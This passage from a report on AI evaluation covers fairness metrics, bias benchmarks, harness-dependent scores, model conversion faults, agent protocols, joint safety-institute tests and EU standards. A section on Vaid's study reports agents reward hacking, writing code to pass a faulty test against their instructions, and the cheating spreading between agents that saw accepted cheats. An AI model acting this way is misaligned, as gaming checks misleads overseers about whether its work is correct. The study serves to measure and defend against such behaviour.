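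US officials are also about to have less data. On the day of its vote on the four-fifths rule, the EEOC decided to stop requiring annual reports from large companies on the racial, ethnic and gender make-up of their workforces, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026). Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, argued that companies had misused the data to favour some groups and that investigators could still demand it when necessary. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the change, said discrimination would become harder to prove. The reports covered employees and not applicants, so they could not show whether a hiring program was biased, but they helped investigators decide where to look.

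Small groups make unequal treatment hard to measure, even with complete data. Testing two sexes, five ethnic groups and three age bands together produces 30 groups, so a test set of 3,000 people would have an average of 100 in each. If 20% of people are true cases, a group of 100 would have about 20, and an estimate that the model catches 80% of them could be off by about 18 points in either direction. Comparing so many groups also produces apparent differences that are due to chance.

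Comparing selection rates by race and by sex separately can hide large differences between subgroups. Suppose an employer receives 100 applications from each of four groups and selects 30 white men, 50 white women, 50 black men and 30 black women. Men and women both have a selection rate of 40%, and so do black and white applicants. Yet black women are selected at only three-fifths the rate of black men. Under the 1978 guidelines, employers did not have to compare such subgroups. The agencies thought that a procedure that was fair by race and by sex was unlikely to harm a subgroup.

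A correction can also stop working after a distribution shift. If group B's base rate in the court example rose from 20% to 30% while the program's error rates stayed the same, its predictive value in that group would rise from 80% to 87%. The program would no longer have equal predictive value across groups, although nobody had changed it. Real shifts usually affect the error rates too. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang et al., 2024) found that corrections could close fairness gaps on data like the training data, but that the models that did best on such data were often not the fairest at new hospitals. Developers therefore have to retest fairness, as well as accuracy, wherever they deploy a model.

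### Question sets for language models

Most of these metrics are meant for models that make one kind of decision. A language model can write a reference, summarise a medical record or rank job applicants, and these tasks may have no single correct answer from which to calculate an error rate. Testers have responded by using sets of questions to check language models for stereotypes.

Parrish and colleagues introduced BBQ, a widely used bias benchmark, in *BBQ: A Hand-Built Bias Benchmark for Question Answering* (2021). It has about 58,000 questions covering nine social categories, including age, race and disability. A question might describe an older and a younger person at a shop and ask which of them struggled with the payment app. When the text gives no evidence, the right answer is that it's impossible to tell. Other versions include the evidence, and the tester checks whether the model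 follows it when it contradicts the stereotype.

For questions without enough evidence, the score is:

bias = (1 − accuracy) × [2 × (stereotyped answers / all answers that name a person) − 1]

Suppose a model correctly answers "unknown" to 900 of 1,000 questions. Of the other 100 answers, 70 match the stereotype and 30 go against it, a difference of 0.4 as a share of those answers. Multiplying this by the error rate of 0.1 gives a bias score of 0.04. A score of 0 can mean that the model never guesses or that its guesses are evenly split, so testers need to report accuracy as well.

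A model could score very well on BBQ and still write warmer reference letters for men than for women. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum and colleagues (2025) tested whether this kind of benchmark predicts bias in realistic tasks. They took three standard measures of gender bias from tests in which a model completes a short sentence about an occupation, and built matching measures for longer texts: bedtime stories, descriptions of imaginary users, and exercises for people learning English.

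Scores on the standard short tests of bias did not correlate significantly with results on longer texts. The model that scored as least biased on the short tests was also the least biased on longer texts no more often than chance would predict. The study covered only gender and occupations, so other benchmarks may do better, but a good score on a short test is weak evidence of low bias on a different task.

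### Paired names in hiring tests

Paired-name tests are closer to a real decision. The tester asks a model to score the same CV several times, changing only the name to suggest a different race or sex. Any consistent difference in the scores therefore comes from the name.

In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked five models to score about 361,000 CVs with randomly assigned experience, education, skills and names. The models gave higher scores to women than to men with similar qualifications, and lower scores to black men. If an employer hired everyone above a given score, these differences would change similar candidates' chances of being hired by about one to three percentage points. Comparing scores by race alone would have grouped black men with black women, who did not face the same penalty.

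Instructions to avoid bias can fail when the task becomes more realistic. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) started with simple hiring prompts on which such instructions seemed to work. They added details such as a company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12% between groups, and the models favoured black over white candidates and women over men. The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias.

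Karvonen and Marks reduced the gap in treatment by identifying the patterns of internal activity associated with race and sex and neutralising them while the models were running. The gap usually fell below 1% and always stayed below 2.5%. This method requires access to the model's inner workings, which a company that rents a model over the internet does not have.

The direction of bias varies across studies. Wilson and Caliskan (2024), in *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, tested models that rank CVs by their similarity to a job description. The models favoured White-associated names in 85% of tests and female-associated names in 11%. These results do not contradict Karvonen and Marks's, because the models and the task were different. But an employer cannot assume from these studies which group its own system will favour, particularly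 as developers have since replaced most of the models tested.

Names are also an imperfect stand-in for people. They can suggest class, age or religion as well as race, and a real CV contains other clues, such as the person's college. Raman and colleagues warn that swapping group terms in a text can produce absurd or misleading results if the tester ignores real differences in the groups' situations.

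### Performance across languages

A model may also serve people worse because of the language they use. *Technical AI Governance in Practice*, which draws on interviews with 35 practitioners and a review of more than 400 audit tools, notes that many evaluations test only one language. The same project built benchmarks in six languages and found that language models' performance was fragile across them.

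*Multi-lingual Functional Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Raji and Venkatasubramanian, 2025) reports results from tests of this kind in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic and Yoruba. The tests use templates for mathematics problems and instruction-following tasks. Each template can generate many versions of a task with different names and numbers, so a model cannot rely on memorised answers.

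Models scored lower on the new mathematics problems than on an older, fixed set, by 24% in English, 17% in French and 18% in Spanish. Their consistency across versions also varied by language. The size of the drop in English suggests that fixed benchmarks exaggerate ability even in the best-served language. A company that relies on them could therefore misjudge both how well its model works and how much its performance differs between languages.

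Bias tests are also hard to translate, because stereotypes differ between countries. A Korean version of BBQ changes or removes some of the American questions and adds new ones. A model with a low bias score in English may never have been tested for the prejudices that matter to its users in Seoul or Lagos.

### Disclosure and evaluation for general-purpose models

Raman and colleagues argue against requiring a fixed outcome, such as each group's selection rate being at least 80% of the highest group's, because fairness depends on context and the developer of a general-purpose model does not know all the contexts in which people will use it. They propose duties to gather and share information instead.

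They argue that removing bias from the model in advance is not enough, because the same output can be harmful in one use and necessary in another. They give the example of racial covenants, old clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races from buying or occupying homes. A model trained never to produce racist language might be unable to help researchers find them.

Under the proposal, companies that supply models would study how their choices of data and training affect fairness once the models are in use. They would also disclose which organisations use their models. These disclosures would help investigators trace a problem to its source and could reveal when the same person faces one model's bias in job applications, housing and education.

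Companies that deploy the models would disclose what they know about the groups their users belong to, how the system personalises its answers, and what people use it for. Sensitive details could go only to auditors and public agencies. Deployers and developers would both test with synthetic and real data, before and after release, and let outsiders test too. For example, a benchmark could detect differences in a model's output, while incident reports might reveal that court officials were relying on faulty transcripts of some speakers.

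The strongest evidence for the proposal is that publicity has sometimes worked. Raman and colleagues cite predictive policing systems that police forces suspended or changed after audits exposed racial disparities. But they describe these as a handful of examples and accept that transparency does not guarantee accountability. They also doubt that market pressure alone would make companies disclose enough, so they want regulation to require disclosure.

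The main objection is that a company could meet every duty to test and disclose and still leave a known gap in place. Someone would have to decide how large a gap is acceptable in each use and have the power to order a correction. Raman and colleagues leave that decision to be made later for each context, which preserves flexibility but does little to help people a system already treats unfairly.

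## Making models, test software and agents work together

A test result describes one model, running in one set-up and scored by one piece of software. Before the model reaches users, engineers may convert it to another format, update it or connect it to other programs. Outsiders may also repeat the test with their own software. If any of these steps changes how the model behaves or how testers measure it, the original result is no longer a good guide to what users will experience. Interoperability therefore affects safety, even though engineers mostly want it for convenience.

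### Moving a model into another format

Developers usually build a model in a framework such as PyTorch or TensorFlow, then run it with different software on phones or servers. Connecting five frameworks directly to six kinds of this software would take 30 converters, but converting through one common format would take only 11.

The best-known common format is ONNX, short for Open Neural Network Exchange. An ONNX file describes a model as a graph of standard operations, such as adding two values or finding the largest in a list. Software that converts a model to ONNX must replace each of the original framework's operations with an ONNX equivalent, and the match is not always exact. For example, PyTorch can find the largest value in each row and its position in one operation, while ONNX needs two.

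*Interoperability in Deep Learning* (Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues, 2023) examined 200 resolved failure reports about the PyTorch and TensorFlow converters for ONNX. The software crashed in 56% of them. In another 33% it produced a model that looked valid but computed something different, which is more dangerous because nothing warns the user. These are shares of reported failures, and most conversions work. When Jajal and colleagues converted 1,605 real models, 20 (about 1%) behaved incorrectly. The converters have also changed since 2023.

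In more recent tests, most of the trouble came from compression. In *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, Rane (2026) converted five public models with four tools and compared the converted models' answers with the originals'. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit precision gave the same answers as the originals on every test input. Many developers also convert models to 8-bit numbers, which take less memory and run faster but are less precise.

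Rane used a tool called ONNX Runtime to make an 8-bit version of ResNet-50, an image classifier. The 8-bit version was only 0.15 percentage points less accurate than the original, but it gave a different answer for about 320 of the 7,854 test images (4.07%). It corrected 102 of the original's mistakes and made 114 new ones. In the other 100 or so cases, it replaced one wrong answer with another.

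Teams commonly accept a converted model if its overall accuracy matches the original's, and this one would have passed. But the new mistakes could fall mainly on one group of people, so a fairness test of the original model would not show whether the converted one was fair. Repeating the conversion can also change the answers, because the tool sets its 8-bit scale from a small sample of images. Two versions made from different samples disagreed on 3.44% of the test images.

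Rane found a way to check a converted model with little computation. Before converting a model, the developer picks the 200 images on which the model's top two answers are most nearly tied, then checks whether the converted model changes any of those answers. The check flagged all 40 image-model versions that had changed at least 0.5% of answers on the full test, and none of the exact conversions. Rane ran the phone software on ordinary computer processors, so the rates on real phones may differ.

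### Running the same benchmark with different software

An evaluation harness is software that gives a benchmark's questions to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Widely used harnesses include the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, Stanford University's HELM and the open-source LM Evaluation Harness.

Two harnesses can give very different scores for the same model. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites LLaMA-65B, an older Meta language model that scored 63.7 with one harness and 48.8 with another on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. In *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?*, Hugging Face describes running three versions of the MMLU testing code on the same models to investigate such differences.

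Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks with ten models. One of their cases shows how a harmless-looking setting can ruin a result:

1. SecEval has 2,189 scored questions, and its software limits each answer to five tokens (words or parts of words). That is enough for a model to name its choices.
2. The service through which the auditors used GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16 tokens, so every request failed and returned an error message.
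3. The scoring software searched the error messages for answer letters. A few letters happened to match the right answers, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.3%.
4. With the limit raised to 16 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 81.4%.

The table shows other cases from the audit. Log-probability scoring compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without having it generate an answer.

| Model and benchmark | First method | Second method | Scores |
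|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4, CTI-Bench (one task) | Ignore unreadable answers | Count them as wrong | 100.0% and 0.2% |
| Primus-Merged, RedSage-Bench | Whole response must match | Start of response must match | 0.3% and 80.0% |
| Gemma-4, RedSage-Bench | Written answers | Log-probability | 45.7% and 86.6% |
| Qwen3.6, RedSage-Bench | Written answers | Log-probability | 85.9% and 59.2% |

Gemma-4's perfect score was based on only two readable answers out of 1,000. It scored 70.9% on the same task when Berriche and colleagues used their own harness, so neither figure in the table was close to its ability. It is harder to tell which model is better in the last two rows, because each scoring method favours a different one and both methods are defensible.

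Such choices also change which model looks best. Under the common harness, nine of the ten models moved at least three places on at least one benchmark. On a 100-question benchmark, all four models specialised for cybersecurity fell by three to seven places. A company that picked a specialised model from the original ranking might have chosen badly. But some of the common harness's settings are debatable, so its ranking may not be correct.

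Updates to the test software can have similar effects. Many harnesses use a second language model to judge written answers. *CARE-MH* (2026), a study of mental health benchmarks, replaced older GPT and Gemini judges with newer ones, and the newer judges consistently gave the same responses lower scores. Someone comparing scores from before and after such a change could conclude that the tested model had become worse when the judge had only become stricter.

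### Records that other people's software can read

Outsiders can explain such differences only if the tester recorded the settings. Each of the eight cybersecurity benchmarks has nine relevant settings, such as the prompt template and the rule for unreadable answers. Berriche and colleagues could not reproduce 44 of these 72 settings from the documentation alone.

Every Eval Ever is an attempt to store AI test results in a common record format. Each record identifies the model, who ran the test and where the result came from. It can also hold the settings, the meaning of the score, and the individual questions and answers. Converters translate results from HELM, Inspect and the LM Evaluation Harness into this format. By May 2026 the collection covered 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, from sources that had used 31 different formats.

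A common format cannot restore information that nobody saved. On average across the 31 formats, only 23% of records include the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. Of all the results, 98% do not identify the service or platform that ran the model.

Detailed records helped Batzner and colleagues explain some failures to reproduce results. They reran three models on 14 HELM benchmarks and compared individual scores with the official ones. On one benchmark, the two runs used different examples because a data-processing step had changed the order of the rows. On another, the official record for a model called Pythia contained only empty answers, which all scored zero. This would have looked like a lack of ability to anyone who saw only the average score.

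Incident records can also lose meaning when software combines them. The AI Incident Database sometimes adds cases years after they happened, so a program that treated entry dates as dates of harm would misdate those cases. A shared format can ensure every record has a severity rating, but the ratings are comparable only if reviewers apply the same standard, and the two experts in the MIT pilot agreed only modestly.

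### Connecting agents to tools and other agents

Agent protocols are shared rules for exchanging requests and results. Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024, a program offering tools sends an agent a description of each tool and its required inputs. The agent can then send the program a request to run a tool, such as one that searches a company's files, and receive the result. Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, lets agents from different makers share descriptions of their abilities and pass tasks to one another.

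A protocol can deliver data intact, but the agent may not recognize that some of it is sensitive and may publish it. In one task from an international test, an agent had to post some messages from a file, one of which contained sensitive information such as a password. Singapore AI Safety Institute and Korea AI Safety Institute (2026) jointly evaluated this risk because agents can expose sensitive data during routine work, even without an attacker.

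The service an agent connects to can also be at fault. In June 2025 Asana, which makes project management software, warned customers that a flaw in its MCP service could have exposed their data to users at other organisations. The flaw was in Asana's implementation, not in the protocol, so testing the agent alone would not have found it.

Tests of connected agents can give very different scores when repeated. LiveMCPBench has 95 tasks that agents complete with MCP tools. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports that 23 runs of the same set-up on LiveMCPBench scored from 57.9% to 76.8%, a difference of 18 tasks. The agent behaved differently from run to run, and the judge model wrote new scoring criteria each time. Fixing the criteria in advance would remove the second source of variation.

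### The joint tests by AI safety institutes

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together AI safety institutes and similar government offices. It has run three joint exercises, mainly to learn how to test. According to NIST, members in the first exercise ran the same model on two testing platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to encourage discussion of how testing tools could work together.

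Singapore, Japan and the UK led the second exercise, which tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya and South Korea as the other participants.

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise, in which the same members tested agents. Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, which used Moonshot. Two agents attempted 156 tasks in each of nine languages, using simulated tools. Some tasks involved malicious users and others involved ordinary requests. Human reviewers judged that the larger agent handled about 46% of tasks safely and the smaller one about 23%. These figures come from a single run per language.

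Translation also introduced faults. If a translator changed a name in the task but not in the tool's data, the tool would fail. Such failures could make an agent look safer. On tasks involving sensitive information, the smaller agent's pass rate was 8 percentage points higher in Farsi than in English. The Canadian team concluded that the agent was worse at using the tools in Farsi, and expected it to become less safe as its Farsi improved.

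Two judge models also scored the agents, usually more leniently than the human reviewers did, so an institute that relied on the judges alone would have reported different results. Depending on the language, one judge disagreed with the reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%.

The UK led the cybersecurity tests, which the EU AI Office and Australia also ran. The testers gave two openly available models 119 hacking puzzles, with ten attempts at each, then changed one setting at a time. Rewording the instructions, removing a tool and doubling the limit on how much text the model could process made little difference to success. Higher temperatures hurt one model, Model E, whose average score on the easier puzzles fell by about 39% between the lowest and highest settings. The exercise's closing summary attributes this weakness to the other model, Model F, but the detailed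 results clearly show it in Model E.

These mostly small effects don't contradict the huge ones in the cybersecurity audit. Berriche and colleagues looked for faults that stopped a model's answers from being produced or counted properly, while the institutes mostly varied settings that worked.

The institutes found faults in the test environment, such as missing files and failed internet connections. A keyword search found signs of them in 13% of Model E's failed attempts and 40% of Model F's. One puzzle told the agent to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and this mismatch caused four of ten attempts to fail. The search could not show how many other failures the faults caused, and Seah and colleagues note that agents could still have solved the puzzles in other ways. In a test for dangerous abilities, though, such faults can make a model look safer than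 it is.

### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent can pass its tests when run alone and still behave badly in a group. Vaid (2026) studied this in 17 experiments, reported in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Reward hacking is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how work is graded. The experiments involved 20,111 agents running on six commercial models, and all were preregistered, meaning that the design and main analysis were fixed before each began.

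Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for checking its code had the wrong expected answer, so correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code to suit particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code or report the fault, but it was cheating if it wrote code to produce that test's wrong answer.

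When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file showing each teammate's code and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Of the agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The 94% figure comes from one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and the comparison with 4% may exaggerate the effect. The cheats arose naturally in these teams, so the agents that saw them may have been working on problems that made cheating more likely. A later experiment avoided this by controlling the number of accepted cheats in the file. Putting one accepted cheat in a file that had none raised gpt-5.6-luna's cheating rate from 44% to 96%. The same change raised gpt-4.1's rate from 9% to 86% and gpt-5.6-terra's from 17% to 58%.

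Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a cheat that the test had accepted. But Vaid cites another study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the older Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats much more often than GPT-5.5, so models from the same company are not all reliably immune.

Catching a cheat was not enough to stop it from spreading. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them went on to cheat. Warnings from honest agents worked much better if they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the file did not show whether the cheat had been accepted, and 82% did if it was marked as accepted.

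Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent could see the previous work of six neighbours. One agent in each network was set to cheat in every round. Among the others, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. The share who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. The 44% and 2% groups formed as the cheating spread, so the gap between them doesn't cleanly show how much cheating neighbours influenced other agents. The effect of warnings is stronger evidence, because Vaid controlled who posted them.

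The cheating did not always persist. When the networks moved to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, so the rates may be very different in other work. Still, a developer who had tested gpt-5.6-luna only on its own would have badly underestimated the risk of putting it in a team. Vaid recommends testing agents with access to one another's graded work, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests.

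### Agent standards and shared faults

Work on common rules for agents is still at an early stage. In February 2026, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of NIST, launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), its three aims are to support industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, to encourage open-source protocols, and to fund or conduct research on agent security and identity.

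NIST presents the initiative largely as a way to increase adoption, warning that innovators could face a fragmented market if agents cannot work together. The research on security and identity is the most relevant to unintended harm, because a system has to know which agent is making a request before it can limit what that agent may do. None of the three aims specifically covers testing how groups of agents behave.

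Industry foundations maintain the main protocols. In June 2025, Google transferred Agent2Agent to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation. This lets competing companies share control of a protocol, but it does not make each company's implementation safe, as Asana's flaw shows.

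A common objection to shared formats and software is that they also spread faults. If every company used the same converter, one bug could affect all their models. Rane's results support this concern. Two of the conversion tools, ExecuTorch and LiteRT, use similar low-level code. On ResNet-50, they changed the answers to the same images about 32 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. A developer who compared the two tools with each other would miss many of the errors, but comparing them with the original model would reveal them. Vaid's shared file had a similar weakness, since it let agents build on each other's work but also showed them how to cheat.

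The objection applies more strongly to relying on a single piece of software than to sharing a format. In the neural network verification competition, for example, a common question format let the organisers use one tool's counterexamples to expose another's false proofs. Every Eval Ever likewise keeps conflicting scores for the same model as separate records so that researchers can look for the cause. It is safer to share formats and records while keeping several independently written tools, and to check important results with more than one.

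## Matching standards and laws across countries

Common formats let engineers exchange models and test results, but laws and standards have to establish how good a result must be. Where these laws and standards differ between countries or don't specify this, a company can pass every check in one market without knowing whether its evidence will be accepted in another.

### From a legal demand to a test result

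The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties on high-risk systems, those that could significantly harm people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates. Others are used in fields the Act lists, such as hiring, critical infrastructure and law enforcement. The companies that supply these systems must meet requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, documentation, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity.

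Article 15 of the Act requires an appropriate level of robustness, which engineers cannot test for directly. The Act leaves the detail to harmonised standards, which are European technical standards that gain legal effect once the EU's Official Journal cites them. If a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to comply with the part of the law that the standard covers. According to the European Commission, public authorities must then prove that it does not. Providers may choose not to follow the standards, but they must then show in some other way that their systems comply.

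Suppose that a company sells a program that detects pneumonia in chest X-rays. With invented requirements and numbers, the steps from law to evidence might be:

1. Law: the system must be appropriately robust.
2. Standard: the provider must test it at hospitals that supplied none of the training data.
3. Metric: the tester measures sensitivity, the share of pneumonia cases that the program flags.
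4. Threshold: sensitivity must be at least 80%.
5. Evidence: a test report shows that the program flagged 34 of 39 cases at a new hospital, or 87%.

The program seems to pass, but with only 39 cases, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 73% to 94%. If it had flagged 348 of 400 cases, also 87%, the range would be 83% to 90%, and the evidence would be good enough. A usable threshold therefore needs a rule about uncertainty as well as a number.

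### Where the chain breaks

Thresholds are the weakest point in the standards for Article 15 of the EU AI Act. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre set out what the standards should contain in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024). It accepts that standards may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system, or a way of measuring robustness that suits all such systems. It wants the standards to define how providers should choose metrics and thresholds, the conditions under which they should test, and the evidence they need to justify their choices.

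This leaves the number to the provider. One company might require 90% sensitivity and another 70%, each with written reasons, and an assessor would have no common figure against which to judge those reasons. Strict criteria could narrow the range, but Europe has not yet published them. Portail Qualité's *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a July summary from Luxembourg's standards authorities, lists the main European drafts, including standards for cybersecurity and for evaluating computer vision. None has "robustness" in its title, although the Commission asked for robustness specifications. International bodies have published a series on assessing the robustness of neural networks, but following it gives no presumption of compliance unless the EU adopts and cites it.

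The evidence can also be unreliable, because the same system may give different results when another laboratory repeats the test. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, propose that standards stop defining reproducibility as identical outputs. A laboratory would fix the settings for a baseline measurement, then vary them in ways that resemble real use and report how much the results changed. Providers would supply a ready-made test environment so that outsiders could repeat the work, and would decide in advance which model updates require a new assessment.

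A model can also meet its threshold while the system around it fails. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a program that predicts when equipment will break down. The danger depends on how operators read the estimate, whether false alarms lead them to ignore its warnings, and how maintenance schedules change.

### The case for stating thresholds

Bisconti and Galisai argue that general AI standards should not contain thresholds, because a miss rate that is acceptable in content moderation would be unacceptable in medical diagnosis. They would put thresholds in sector standards instead. A general standard would define a family of robustness tests. A clinical standard would set the minimum sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy patients the program correctly clears) for stated rates of disease, and a rail standard could apply different limits to the same tests.

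A fixed threshold prevents a provider from picking a limit that its product already meets, and it lets buyers compare products. But companies may aim at the number instead of the purpose behind it, as they can with the four-fifths rule for hiring. The case for fixed thresholds is therefore strongest where specialists already agree on which error matters most, as in much of medicine, and weaker in hiring, where people still dispute which fairness metric to use.

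Even without specifying a numerical threshold, general standards could require providers to set one before testing and to count a test as passed only if the lower end of the range of plausible results clears it. That would suit the checklist the European Commission plans to use when it reviews the standards. In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman, the Commission says that a standard should leave no room for arbitrary choices and that its tests should be reproducible.

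### What three frameworks require

Companies that sell in several countries encounter three main kinds of framework. The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute, is voluntary guidance. ISO/IEC 42001 comes from the International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission. Europe's harmonised standards support the AI Act.

| Framework | What it requires | Legal effect in the EU | Process or product |
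|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | Nothing; it recommends ways to identify, measure, manage and document risks | None | Guidance on both, with no certificate |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A management system for an organisation's AI work | None by itself | Certifies a process |
| EN 18286, the first harmonised standard | A quality management system for providers | Presumption of compliance with the duties it covers | Covers a process |
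| Harmonised standards in development | Requirements on matters such as data, logging and human oversight | None until the EU cites them | Mainly the product |

The NIST framework recommends that organisations record a system's potential impacts, the limits of its knowledge, its test methods and the risks that remain after safeguards. A company can do all of this without having to reach any particular score.

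Outside auditors can certify companies to ISO/IEC 42001, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, sets requirements for those auditors. The certificate shows that a company has a system for managing its AI work, but not that a particular model passed a particular test, so a hospital should not treat a supplier's certificate as evidence about the supplier's X-ray program.

Under the Commission's checklist, requirements in European standards should concern a product's design and properties, not a company's competence or resources. But Article 17 of the AI Act separately requires providers to have a quality management system, which EN 18286 covers. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes the standard as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's whole life. The only AI standard with a presumption of compliance is therefore about how a provider organises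 its work. The provider's AI system must still satisfy Article 15 separately before it goes on the market. Depending on the system, either the provider or an outside body assesses whether it does.

### Crosswalks

A crosswalk is a table that matches the clauses of two frameworks so that a company can reuse its work on one when complying with the other. Harmonised standards include an official crosswalk in an annex, which maps their clauses to the articles of the law. The table below shows one row of a crosswalk, with the last two lines added to compare meaning and evidence.

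| | AI Act, Article 17 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| Clause | Quality management system | AI management system |
| Aim | Keep high-risk systems within the law | Help an organisation manage its use or supply of AI |
| Meaning of "risk" | Harm to people's health, safety or rights | Effects on what the organisation is trying to achieve |
| Evidence that would fit | Tests showing that safeguards protect the people affected | Records showing that the organisation identified and treated its risks |

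The Commission ruled ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for Article 17 of the EU AI Act, although their headings match well, because the two differ fundamentally in their idea of risk and in the purpose of the management system. A simple crosswalk of headings would miss these differences. The JRC likewise observes that international AI standards tend to protect the objectives of the organisations using AI.

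For example, an employer might record the risk of lawsuits over a biased hiring program and buy insurance against them. This would reduce the employer's risk, but the program would still reject the same applicants. ISO/IEC 42001 also calls for an assessment of a system's effects on people, so a careful company may already have much of the evidence it needs for the Act. An assessor would have to look at that evidence, because the certificate alone does not show that it exists.

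Even when two frameworks require the same thing, the evidence for meeting the requirement can differ. If both require a robustness test, one laboratory might add noise to X-rays while another collects images from a new hospital, and a good result on the first test is weak evidence of a good result on the second. Small settings can also affect results, as the limit on answer length did in the cybersecurity audit by Berriche and colleagues. A crosswalk meant to reduce testing therefore needs columns for the metric, the test conditions and the threshold.

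Bisconti and Galisai warn that if a standard's annex does not trace each requirement to a specific legal provision, the presumption of compliance weakens and litigation becomes more likely.

### Documentation in eight frameworks

Documents should be easier to share across borders than thresholds, since a company can send the same file to several regulators. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, researchers and civil society groups, tested this idea by comparing documentation requirements for foundation models, the general-purpose models that developers build many products on. *Documenting the Impacts of Foundation Models*, by Tanjaya and Pratt, later built on the comparison.

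It covered the AI Act, a 2023 US executive order, the NIST framework, the UK's AI white paper, the OECD's AI principles, the Council of Europe's AI convention, the Seoul commitments by AI companies, and the G7's Hiroshima code of conduct. The frameworks commonly mentioned documentation, most often technical documentation, instructions for use, information about datasets, and incident reports. Most gave little detail about the content or format of these documents.

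For example, the AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, the NIST framework recommends reporting on incidents and performance, and the Hiroshima code asks for "appropriate documentation" of reported incidents. The comparison found no equivalent requirement in the US order. A crosswalk could put the first three in one row, but a developer would still not know whether one report would satisfy all three.

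The frameworks also applied to different models. The AI Act's extra duties for the most powerful models started at 10²⁵ computing operations in training, while the US order's general reporting threshold was 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would have passed only the European threshold. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which ended the mismatch by eliminating the American requirement.

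The Partnership on AI recommended that governments first agree on which models to cover, and that standards bodies then agree on the form and content of the main documents. This would make it much easier to compare models from different countries. However, a common template would not make the tests behind the documents comparable. The Partnership also acknowledges that experts disagree on the best ways to manage AI risks.

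### British and American tools

Two countries with similar aims can also build different kinds of tools. In *Examining the landscape of tools for trustworthy AI*, a 2024 study for the research organisation RAND Europe, Gunashekar, van Soest and colleagues identified 233 tools. About 70% had links to the United States and 28% to the United Kingdom, and only four were joint projects.

| Share of each country's tools | US | UK |
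|---|---|---|
| Technical, such as testing software | 72% | 56% |
| Procedural, such as checklists and guidelines | 30% | 58% |
| Educational | 9% | 12% |
| Involved academia | 27% | 9% |

Some tools belong to more than one category. The pattern suggests that American suppliers may be more likely to offer a test score, and British suppliers a completed assessment, even if both say their evidence is about fairness. Both kinds of evidence could be useful, but one can't substitute for the other.

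Gunashekar and colleagues recommend that the two countries use a common vocabulary and build interoperable tools. They also found little evidence that anyone had formally assessed whether existing tools work. If two governments recognised each other's tools without such assessments, they could spread ineffective ones. The study took eight weeks and ended in January 2024, so its counts are early and incomplete.

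### Europe's late standards

The EU has tried to connect law to testing more fully than any of the voluntary frameworks, but the work has taken far longer than planned. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated on 21 October 2026, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, in May 2023 to write the standards for high-risk systems by April 2025. After they missed that deadline, the Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August, which they also missed.

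According to the JRC in 2024, one cause was that members of the drafting committee struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. In February 2025, the Commission reviewed all the drafts and found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. Europe also needed a new standard for Article 17 because ISO/IEC 42001 was judged unsuitable.

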